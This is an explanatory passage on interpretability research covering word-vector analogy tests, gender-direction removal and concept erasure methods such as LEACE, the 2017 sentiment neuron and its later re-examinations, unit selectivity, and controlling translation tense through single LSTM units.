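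The exclusion rule makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. For "snow is to white as sugar is to ...", the correct answer is "white", which the program is not allowed to return because it appears in the question. Rogers and colleagues think this explains why accuracy drops again when the second word and the answer are extremely similar.

In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) had 665 people rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation in one word pair was to the relation in another, and checked whether the cosine between the two pairs' offsets predicted the ratings. It predicted them best for relations in which a person uses an instrument (soldier and gun). It failed completely for similar things (car and auto), contrasts (old and young) and attributes that a thing lacks (fire and cold). We should probably expect it to fail for contrasts,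 because "old" and "young" are each the opposite of the other, but the offset from "old" to "young" is the reverse of the offset from "young" to "old".

The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's similarity ratings sometimes depend on the order, so no set of vectors can fit all of those ratings under this measure. People who saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run" rated the similarity of the relations 4.76 on average, while people who saw them in the other order rated it 2.36. The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25.

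### A better measure of regularity

So far, the failures could mean that word vectors lack consistent offsets, or only that the standard test is a poor way to find them. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, tried to separate the two. Suppose the question is "a is to b as c is to d", all vectors have length 1, o = b − a is the offset we add and o′ = d − c is the one we would need. Apart from a common scale, the score of the correct answer is

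(c + o) · d = c · d + o · o′ + o · c.

The last term is the same for every candidate. o · o′ measures whether the offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to measure. But in the Google News vectors, it was usually much smaller than c · d, which measures only how similar the third word is to the answer.

The same algebra explains why the test does so badly without the exclusion rule. For d to beat c, we need

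o · o′ > 1 − c · d.

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o′, so o has to go more than halfway from c to d. The toy offset of 0.6 was too short. Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets are usually long enough but point in different directions. If o and o′ are equally long, the cosine between them has to exceed 0.5, but in the Google News vectors the average for inflections such as "student" and "students" was only about 0.3. So a relation can have a clear common direction and still fail the unrestricted test.

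Parallel offsets don't prove that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country either. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing points in roughly the same direction as the offset from China to Ottawa, simply because countries differ from capitals. To test for the specific pairings, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the second words within each relation and compared the offsets of the true pairs with those of the shuffled pairs. Their "pairing consistency" score is the probability that two randomly chosen true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance.

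| Type of relation in BATS | Standard test | Question words allowed | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 69% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Word formation (bake, baker) | 16% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | 6% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

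(Accuracy on world knowledge does not fall when the question words are allowed, probably because one of them is sometimes the correct answer.)

All four scores are above chance (artificial relations made from randomly matched words scored 0.5), so the regularity is real. It is strong for inflections but weak for world knowledge, where shuffled pairs are almost as parallel as true ones. The standard test can also rank sets of vectors wrongly. Numberbatch, a set that draws on a database of facts as well as text, scored only 36 per cent on inflections in the standard test but had the highest pairing consistency of the six sets compared, 0.92.

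### Removing a gender direction

Combining several word pairs can give a useful direction even if the pairs' individual offsets agree only roughly. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did this to edit word vectors in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They worried that programs for tasks like web search would pick up gender stereotypes from the vectors. For instance, a search for computer science students might rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in the name.

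To find the gender direction, they first took ten pairs of words, such as she and he, woman and man, and Mary and John. A single pair is unreliable, partly because words have several meanings ("man" is also a verb). They then took the difference between the two vectors in each pair and used principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for the most variation among the ten differences. This direction, g, accounted for far more than any other.

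The second step, neutralising, removes g from every word that is not gendered by definition. For a word vector w, and with g of length 1, the new vector is

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|.

This method ablates a direction, as described earlier, and then rescales the vector to length 1. To decide which words to leave alone, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gendered words with the help of dictionary definitions and trained a linear classifier on them, which produced a list of 6,449 gendered words out of 3 million.

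The third step, equalising, deals with pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ in gender and in nothing else. Let ν be the average of the two vectors with the component along g removed. The new vectors are

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g.

Suppose that vectors have three numbers and that g is the third axis, with positive values for female:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
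| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0.68, 0.73, 0) |
| grandmother | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | (0.88, 0, 0.47) |
| grandfather | (0.96, 0, −0.28) | (0.88, 0, −0.47) |

Before the edit, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.77 with "grandmother" and 0.44 with "grandfather"; afterwards, it has a similarity of 0.60 with both. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that equalising also makes it harder for a program to distinguish "to grandfather a regulation", which is a normal phrase, from "to grandmother a regulation", which is not.

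To test the method, they searched the Google News vectors for word pairs whose offset was parallel to the one between "she" and "he", and asked crowd workers to judge the 150 best. For 19 per cent of these pairs, such as nurse and surgeon, most of the workers saw a stereotype. After the edit, the share fell to 6 per cent. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

### The trouble with the analogy evidence

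The analogy in the title of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues comes from the ordinary offset method, so the exclusion rule applies. The same is true of the popular example "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". Nissim and colleagues point out that the program could not have given the unbiased answer, "doctor". When they dropped the rule, the offset method returned "doctor" for this example and "computer programmer" for the one in the title.

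However, this doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without the rule, the program repeats a word from the question almost regardless of what is asked, so an answer of "doctor" is very weak evidence about bias. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to measure them.

The results of the search for parallel pairs also depend on its settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues required the two words to be within a certain distance of each other and used only the 50,000 most common words. With these settings, Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" as the counterpart to "doctor". They got "nurse" or "doctors" with a smaller distance, and "gynecologist", the 51,839th most common word, with the full vocabulary. Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias in which the researchers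 accidentally reversed their query and still found an answer that seemed to support their point.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested for bias without using analogies. They measured how far each occupation word lies along the direction from "he" to "she", and compared this with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male the occupation is. The correlation was 0.51. This test does not involve the exclusion rule, and it seems to be better evidence than the analogies that the vectors reflect stereotypes.

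### What was left after the removal

Removing g may not remove gender from the vectors, even if g measures gender well. Gonen and Goldberg tested this on the edited vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They left out words gendered by definition, then took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before the edit and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she". An algorithm that divides vectors into two groups by closeness, without gender labels, still separated the two sets with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy, down from 98 per cent.

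Removing the gender direction, one of 300, hardly changes how similar most words are to one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that sorts job applications could therefore still learn to favour words associated with men. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

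They got similar results for a method by Zhao and colleagues (2018), who trained new word vectors to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which can then be dropped. Without that coordinate, the nonlinear classifier was still 97 per cent accurate. So gender was not confined to a single coordinate, even though the training was designed to put it there.

### Repeated projection

One answer is to remove more directions and to learn them from the data. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated these steps with a new classifier each time. Elazar and colleagues also used this procedure on BERT.

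On 150,000 word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in separating male-leaning and female-leaning words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4 per cent, but removing the differences of ten hand-picked pairs like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered it only to 80.7. Gender is apparently spread over many more directions than people would think of. The two sets of words also no longer formed separate groups, whereas they still did in Gonen and Goldberg's test.

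But a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85 per cent accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear classifier's failure to recover gender does not mean that another will fail. Much of the bias among neighbours also remained. For profession words, the correlation between a word's original gender leaning and the share of its neighbours with a particular leaning fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

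### Erasure in one step

Removing dozens of directions can also damage other information, as the random removals in BERT showed, but removing one can be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of repeated projection did, and it changed the neighbours of other words less.

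*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works by proving that a linear classifier cannot do better than one that ignores the vectors if, and only if, all groups have the same average vector. "Better" here means a lower error on the convex measures generally used to train such classifiers, not a higher percentage of correct answers. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier computes a weighted sum, so its average output for a group is its output for the group's average vector. For a convex measure, the average error in a group is at least as large as the error of that average output. If the groups have the same average vector, giving this one output for every input would therefore do at least as well.

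Repeated projection takes many rounds because the direction a classifier uses generally differs from the difference between the averages, so removing it still leaves the averages apart. The method in *LEACE* makes them equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ],

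where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the coordinates. Every vector moves only along δ. The distance it moves takes into account that other coordinates are correlated with the one we remove, which is why the change can be smaller than with an ordinary projection.

To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, this method removed 17 dimensions. Repeated projection removed 360 over 20 rounds, and the information was still readable afterward. The new method's effect on BERT's word predictions was mild up to layer 8 and largest in layer 11, while repeated projection had its largest effect in layer 6. The earlier peak may have been a side effect of removing so many dimensions.

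The change is also small enough to apply at every layer. Erasing part-of-speech information throughout LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is much cleaner evidence that a language model uses parts of speech than the earlier experiments with BERT gave.

### What the guarantee leaves out

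The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. For example, one coordinate might be 0 for all male words, −1 for half of the female words and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way will not use the coordinate, but a rule that checks whether the value differs from 0 will identify every female word. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can stop all nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute without destroying useful information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. *Shielded Representations* (2023) partly addresses this by training a small neural network to find the protected attribute and using its gradients to decide how to move each vector, but the result depends on which network is trained.

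A classifier can also become biased again when it is retrained on vectors from which gender has been erased. *LEACE* tested a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors for their short biographies. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. Retraining the classifier on the new vectors raised the gap to 0.158, although no linear classifier could predict gender from them over the dataset as a whole.

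One possible reason, which Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned about, is that gender might be hidden across a whole dataset but still readable among the nurses in it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable in many cases. Suppose that 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men in a dataset are nurses, the rest are engineers, and one coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers. Its average is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. We could make the averages equal, and keep the difference between the professions, by lowering the value by 0.6 for every woman. But the coordinate would then distinguish female nurses from male nurses, which it didn't before. More generally, if an attribute and the task are correlated, an edit can hide the attribute from linear readers both overall and within each task group only by removing the linear information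 about the task.

He and colleagues found this in real data as well. They erased the presence of a chest tube from the vectors that three networks computed for 19,237 chest X-rays. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the others. After the erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier that saw only the vectors did worse overall at detecting tubes than one could do from the diagnosis alone. Their version of the method instead equalises the averages within each diagnosis, so one can still guess the tube from the diagnosis. As with the original, the guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and for the data used to fit the method.

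## The sentiment neuron of 2017 and its re-examination

Zhao and colleagues trained word vectors to keep gender in one coordinate, but gender was still readable from the other coordinates after they dropped that one. The opposite seemed to happen in some recurrent networks, where a single unit tracked a concept closely although nobody had trained the network to put the concept there. The best-known case is the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found. Another group had found units that tracked simpler patterns two years earlier.

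### Units for quotations and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They coloured passages according to the value of one unit at a time. One unit's value started high on each line and slowly fell until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, code comments or the brackets after an "if", and one rose with the indentation of the code.

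It is easy to see how such units could help. A closing quotation mark is only likely if a quotation is open, and a line break is only likely when the line is nearly full. To see how an LSTM can keep track of this, we need its update rule:

c_t = f ⊙ c_{t−1} + i ⊙ g

h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here c is the cell state, h is the hidden state, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. At every step, the network computes f, i, o and g from the new character and the previous hidden state. The numbers in the gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and those in g lie between −1 and 1. The gates set how much of its old value each cell keeps (f), how much of the new value g it adds (i), and how much of the result appears in the hidden state (o).

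Suppose a cell starts at −1. For ordinary characters, f is 1 and i is 0, so the cell keeps its value. At a quotation mark, f is 0, i is 1, and g has the opposite sign to the cell's old value, so the cell switches to +1 at the opening mark and back to −1 at the closing one.

Karpathy and colleagues note that a person could write the weights for a cell like this by hand, but that nobody had shown that a network learns them from real text. There was some reason to doubt that it would, because their training carried error signals back over only 100 characters. The quotation cell still kept its value through quotations of about 230 characters. The researchers suggest that the cell first developed on short quotations and then also worked on longer ones.

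The experiment shows that these patterns can be read from single units. It does not show that the network relied on those units, because Karpathy and colleagues did not change them. Some indirect evidence suggests that the network relied on such information. It predicted text better than a model that sees only the last 20 characters, and its advantage was largest for special characters that depend on text further back. But it could have taken this information from other units.

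### A language model of Amazon reviews

Radford and colleagues wanted to learn a useful representation of text without labels. Earlier attempts had done poorly at recognising sentiment, and the team suspected that one reason was that the training text consisted of novels. They therefore chose 82 million Amazon product reviews, written between 1996 and 2014 and totalling 38 billion bytes.

The network is a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. In this variant of the LSTM, the rule for updating the state depends more strongly on the character just read. The network was trained on a single pass through the reviews, which took a month on four graphics processors. Its final error was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 0.46 for the correct next byte.

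To classify a text, they ran the network over it, took the final cell state and squeezed each of its 4,096 numbers into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a linear probe on these numbers with labelled examples.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe labelled 91.8 per cent correctly as positive or negative. The best earlier system, which combined 30 models, had reached 90.2 per cent. OpenAI, where Radford and colleagues worked, announced in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that the probe needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier network and 232 to match the best earlier system, each of which had used 6,920.

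The advantage was mostly limited to reviews, as might be expected of a network trained only on product reviews. The probe also beat earlier systems on two other sets of review sentences, one of which probably overlapped with the training text. But it scored 94.6 per cent at telling subjective from objective sentences, below the best earlier system's 95.5, and it did badly at judging how similar two image captions are in meaning.

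### One unit out of 4,096

Radford and colleagues trained the probe with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the error. They noticed that the resulting probe used surprisingly few units, and that one unit's weight stood out from the rest.

Suppose that one unit has the value s, the sentiment of the text, and another has the value 0.5s. A probe can recover s by giving the first unit a weight of 1, or the second a weight of 2, or by combining them. The L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the first unit. An L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights, is lowest with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The L1 probe therefore gives the weaker unit no weight, even though s can be recovered exactly from that unit alone. Such a probe can find the unit that expresses sentiment most strongly, but a weight of zero on the other units doesn't show that they lack the information.

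On full-length film reviews from IMDB, the unit's final values formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. Labelling a review as positive whenever the value exceeded a fixed threshold was correct for 92.30 per cent of the test reviews. A probe using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent, and the best system at the time reached 94.09 per cent. From the 0.58-point gap between the single unit and the full probe, Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network kept.

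The unit's value changes as the network reads. Words like "best" or "horrendous" shift it strongly, and it also changes a lot at the ends of phrases and sentences. OpenAI gives the example of a review complaining that 99.8 per cent of something "got lost in the film". The value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment by itself.

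On a much larger set of 598,000 Yelp reviews, the method's accuracy with all units levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that uses the 500,000 most common short word sequences.

Radford and colleagues suggest several reasons. Yelp reviews are about businesses, so they cover topics like hospitality and location, which matter little in product reviews. The network processes text byte by byte and seems to focus on the last few sentences of a long text. There is also a limit to what a linear probe on a fixed network can learn, however many labels it gets.

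### Holding the unit at +1 or −1

Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. OpenAI called this "a direct dial to control the sentiment".

The published evidence is a table of ten samples, five generated with the unit at +1 and five with it at −1. The positive samples include praise for trousers and a hammock. The negative samples include the phrase "a waste of time and money", but also "Great little item" and "great product but no seller". Radford and colleagues acknowledge that negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and suggest that this may come from the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

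The two columns of samples clearly differ, so the unit plausibly affects the output. However, Radford and colleagues did not measure how often the reviews had the intended sentiment. They also published no samples for values between −1 and +1, which would help show whether the unit can adjust sentiment gradually.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of fixing the sentiment unit while studying how easily an attacker could produce fake reviews with a chosen sentiment. They gave a network of the same design 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and had it write 20 new reviews for each, with and without the sentiment unit fixed at +1 or −1. They then used a BERT classifier with about 96 per cent accuracy to check whether the new reviews had the same sentiment as the originals.

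| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentiment, unit left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Same sentiment, unit fixed | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Fluency (1 to 5), unit left alone | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Fluency (1 to 5), unit fixed | 3.47 | 2.88 |

Fixing the unit improved results by 7.5 points on Amazon reviews and made no clear difference on Yelp reviews. About 30 per cent of the reviews still had the wrong sentiment according to the classifier, which is more than the classifier's errors can explain. Fixing the unit had no consistent effect on human ratings of fluency.

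These results are weaker than the 2017 samples would suggest, but the test was different. Every text began with a real review that already had the target sentiment, so the network's other units carried that information whether or not the experimenters fixed the sentiment unit. A better test would start from neutral text, or from a review with the opposite sentiment, and measure how often the continuation matches the sentiment set by the unit.

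### Why one unit might have been enough

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network represented sentiment so simply, and offer two guesses. The first is that tracking sentiment greatly helps a network predict the text in billions of bytes of reviews. If a customer has complained about the packaging, the next sentence is more likely to be another complaint than a recommendation. They see the unit as a larger example of what Karpathy and colleagues had found with units that track quotations and line positions.

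This explains why the network represents sentiment somewhere, but not why it uses a single unit. Their other guess is that the network may align concepts with individual units because the gates in an LSTM act on each unit separately.

The two-unit network from the beginning shows why this could matter. Its activation was (2, 1), with sentiment along d = (0.6, 0.8) and formality along e = (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose the network has to keep the sentiment but erase the formality. The result should be 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The forget gate multiplies each coordinate separately, so it would need the values 0.6 and 1.6, but a gate cannot exceed 1. The added term i ⊙ g would have to make up the difference, and so would have to depend on the current state in the right way. If the first unit instead carried only sentiment and the second only formality, a forget gate of (1, 0) would be enough.

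Sentiment, formality, quotations and line positions probably need to last for different lengths of time in real text. It therefore seems reasonable to expect an LSTM's cell state to hold more concepts in single units than a transformer's residual stream, where no operation acts on the axes separately. But Radford and colleagues did not test this, for example by training a network on the same data with a different update rule.

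### Other networks trained on the same reviews

Radford and colleagues found a similar unit in another network with almost the same settings, which they describe in a version of their paper submitted to a 2018 conference. They picked the network's best single unit on separate validation data, and it labelled 92.42 per cent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.30 per cent for the original unit.

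The experiment soon became faster to repeat. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network of the same size and type on three passes through the Amazon reviews in four hours, using 128 graphics processors and less precise arithmetic. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained their own copy and again found one unit that strongly predicted sentiment. In both copies, the unit had the opposite sign from the original, so negative values meant positive sentiment.

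The opposite sign is not evidence against the unit, because the sign a cell ends up with after training is a matter of chance. Reversing the sign of any LSTM cell, along with the weights that produce and read it, gives a network that computes exactly the same thing. Anyone who wants to control the network therefore has to check the sign first.

All these copies share the original's design and training data, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of network. OpenAI believed the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. A useful test would be to train a transformer on the same reviews and examine its units one by one.

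Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained both types of network on the Amazon reviews, but they compared only how well the networks classified text. They also kept training all the weights on each labelled dataset instead of reading sentiment from a fixed network. The table below gives their results. The F1 score combines the share of the emotions in the texts that a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

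| Task | Multiplicative LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford treebank, positive or negative (accuracy) | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Tweets about a company and its products, including neutral ones (accuracy) | 78.2% | 81.2% |
| Eight emotions in tweets (average F1) | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The transformer was only slightly better on the treebank but much better at recognising emotions such as fear and surprise. The comparison isn't quite fair to the LSTM design, because the transformer processed fragments of words while the LSTM processed one character at a time, as the earlier model had. It also doesn't show whether the transformer had a sentiment unit. Later researchers mostly looked for a sentiment direction in transformers, partly because single units in transformers tend to be harder to interpret.

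### Removing the unit from the probe

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the claim that one unit holds almost all the information about sentiment. They trained probes on the original network's final cell state, using either all the units, only the sentiment unit, or every unit except that one.

| Units available to the probe | Stanford treebank | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
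| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Accuracy on the treebank was slightly higher without the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest take this as a sign that the unit can interfere with classification, but the difference is only about two test sentences and is probably noise. On the other three datasets, leaving the unit out lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points. A linear probe therefore does nearly as well with only the remaining 4,095 units.

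Radford and colleagues tested the unit alone on IMDB, the dataset on which it performs best relative to the full set of units. On the treebank, the unit alone makes about 40 per cent more errors than all the units together. One reason may be that a long IMDB review expresses its sentiment repeatedly, while a single sentence from the treebank may do so only once and less directly.

Donnelly and Roegiest then asked how many other units it takes to match the sentiment unit. They removed units from the treebank probe, from largest weight to smallest, and accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit when about 100 were left. They also trained a probe on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these probes did better than the sentiment unit alone.

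A hundred units are only 2.4 per cent of the network, so sentiment must be spread widely over it. This refutes the conclusion that Radford and colleagues drew from the small gap on IMDB. The gap showed that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit already provides, but they could still contain much of the same information, like the weaker unit in the example with the L1 penalty. Still, the sentiment unit is unusual, because replacing it takes dozens of ordinary units.

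The experiment provides much less evidence about what the unit does while the network runs. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the probe's input, after the network had read the whole text with the unit in place. At every step, an LSTM computes each cell from the entire previous hidden state, so the sentiment unit can influence all the others. Some of the sentiment information in the other units could therefore be a copy of what the sentiment unit held a few characters earlier.

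One could test how much the network depends on the unit by holding it at zero while the network reads, then training a sentiment probe on the other units. If the probe still worked, the network would have to track sentiment independently elsewhere. One could also measure how much worse the network gets at predicting the next byte of a review when the unit is held at zero. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest report such an experiment, so we do not know how strong the dependence is. The effect of fixing the unit during generation suggests that it has some influence, which is compatible with sentiment also being readable from many other units.

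### One word at the end

Radford and colleagues had noticed that the network seemed to focus on the end of a text. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this weakness by adding the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example. Their probes used all the units.

| Word added | Stanford treebank | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
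| "Wonderful" | 52.2% | 57.2% | 77.1% | 91.2% |
| "Terrible" | 72.2% | 59.5% | 48.0% | 90.7% |

On the three sets of short texts, adding one word cut accuracy to between 48 and 77 per cent, close to guessing in several cases. The IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and one added word hardly affected them, but ten added words cut accuracy to between 50 and 53 per cent.

The problem comes largely from using the final state. When Donnelly and Roegiest instead averaged each unit's value over the whole text, accuracy on the treebank was 89 per cent with either word added. With no word added, averaging lowered accuracy on the treebank's short texts from 91.8 to 88.0 per cent but raised it slightly on IMDB.

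About 30 to 40 per cent of the misclassified texts were the same for the final-state and averaged versions, and many of these express their sentiment indirectly. One describes a film as the result of putting Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas in a blender. Neither version seems to capture this sort of remark, so the network may be tracking something closer to a running tally of favourable and unfavourable wording than sentiment in the full sense.

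### Selective units and important units

Donnelly and Roegiest connect their results to earlier doubts about single units in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are also the ones that matter most to the network. They measured the selectivity of a unit as

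selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In one that classifies small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

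Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depend heavily on single directions tend to generalise badly. They trained some networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. As the researchers removed more units, these networks lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that generalised worst.

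Donnelly and Roegiest read this as evidence that relying on interpretable units may be a sign of overfitting. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which measured reliance on units in general, not on interpretable ones. The sentiment network was also trained on its 38 billion bytes of text only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise them.

There are other reasons not to apply the selectivity result directly to the sentiment unit. An image classifier has to output the classes, while the review network has to predict bytes and uses sentiment only as an intermediate feature, if at all. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for such features. Their formula also assumes that activations are never negative, but the sentiment unit ranges from −1 to 1.

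Ablating one unit at a time can also be misleading, because if two units do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect and both look unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes experiments in which another group removed many units together and found that selective units did seem to help. It also cites a 2018 study by Ukita, in which removing units selective for edge orientation harmed image classification more than removing less selective ones.

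A different approach is to change selectivity during training and test whether the network performs worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos did this by penalizing class selectivity. Class-selective units turned out to be unnecessary, and in a follow-up study, lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturally degraded images. This is stronger evidence than single ablations, but it shows only that networks can work without selective units. A network trained without the penalty may still rely on them.

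### Changing the tense of a translation

For language, the most careful early test of control through single units came from machine translation. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied LSTM networks that translate English sentences. The encoder, which reads the sentence, produces a vector of 500 units for each word, and the decoder writes the translation from these vectors. Bau and colleagues trained three networks for each of five target languages on United Nations documents, and three more that only copied English.

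Their method finds important units without labels. If a unit represents something useful, separately trained networks should have a similar unit, so they scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another network. To check the ranking, they set units to zero before the decoder ran and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Removing the 50 top-ranked units of an English–Spanish network lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 or 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked. Because this test changes the network as it runs, it shows that the decoder uses the top-ranked units.

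Some of these units are easy to interpret. Many track the position of a word in the sentence, and others respond to text inside brackets, to months or to numbers that open a line. One unit in an English–Arabic network tends to be positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. It recognises irregular forms like "held" as well as endings like "-ed", though it also responds weakly to plural nouns such as "videos", which end like present-tense verbs. Some units in the networks for other languages correlate with it, but the correlation is much weaker in networks that only copy English, which makes sense because copying a verb doesn't require working out its tense.

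To control a translation, Bau and colleagues changed a unit's value only on the words they wanted to affect. They set it to

α = μ₁ + β (μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average on words with the original property, such as past tense, and μ₂ is its average on words with the wanted one. With β = −1, the unit takes the average value for the wanted property, and more negative values of β push it further. They then let the decoder translate, and a program checked whether the corresponding word in the translation had the wanted property.

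| Change (English to Spanish) | Units changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Singular or plural | 5 | 37% |
| Grammatical gender | 5 | 21% |

These are the best rates they found after trying different values. For tense, the change lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Failed attempts often left the translation with no clear tense, as happened for 25 per cent of the past-tense verbs and 42 per cent of the present-tense ones. Only 7 per cent of the past-tense verbs stayed in the past.

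In some examples, the translation shifts gradually as a unit's value changes. When the network translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into Spanish, the verb moved from the simple past ("apoyó") through the imperfect ("apoyaba") to the present ("apoya"). Chinese, which does not usually mark tense, required a much larger change in value. Changing a value too much produces nonsense. For "The interested parties", raising a unit for grammatical number first turned the Spanish plural into a correct singular, "La parte interesada", and then into "Gran útil", which is singular but means roughly "great useful".

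Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are harder to control because they are spread over more units, although changing more than five units did not help. Spanish grammar may also partly explain the low success rate for gender. Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so changing the gender often requires a different noun with a similar meaning, and there may be few suitable ones. In one successful example, the network replaced the feminine "cuestiones" with the masculine "temas".

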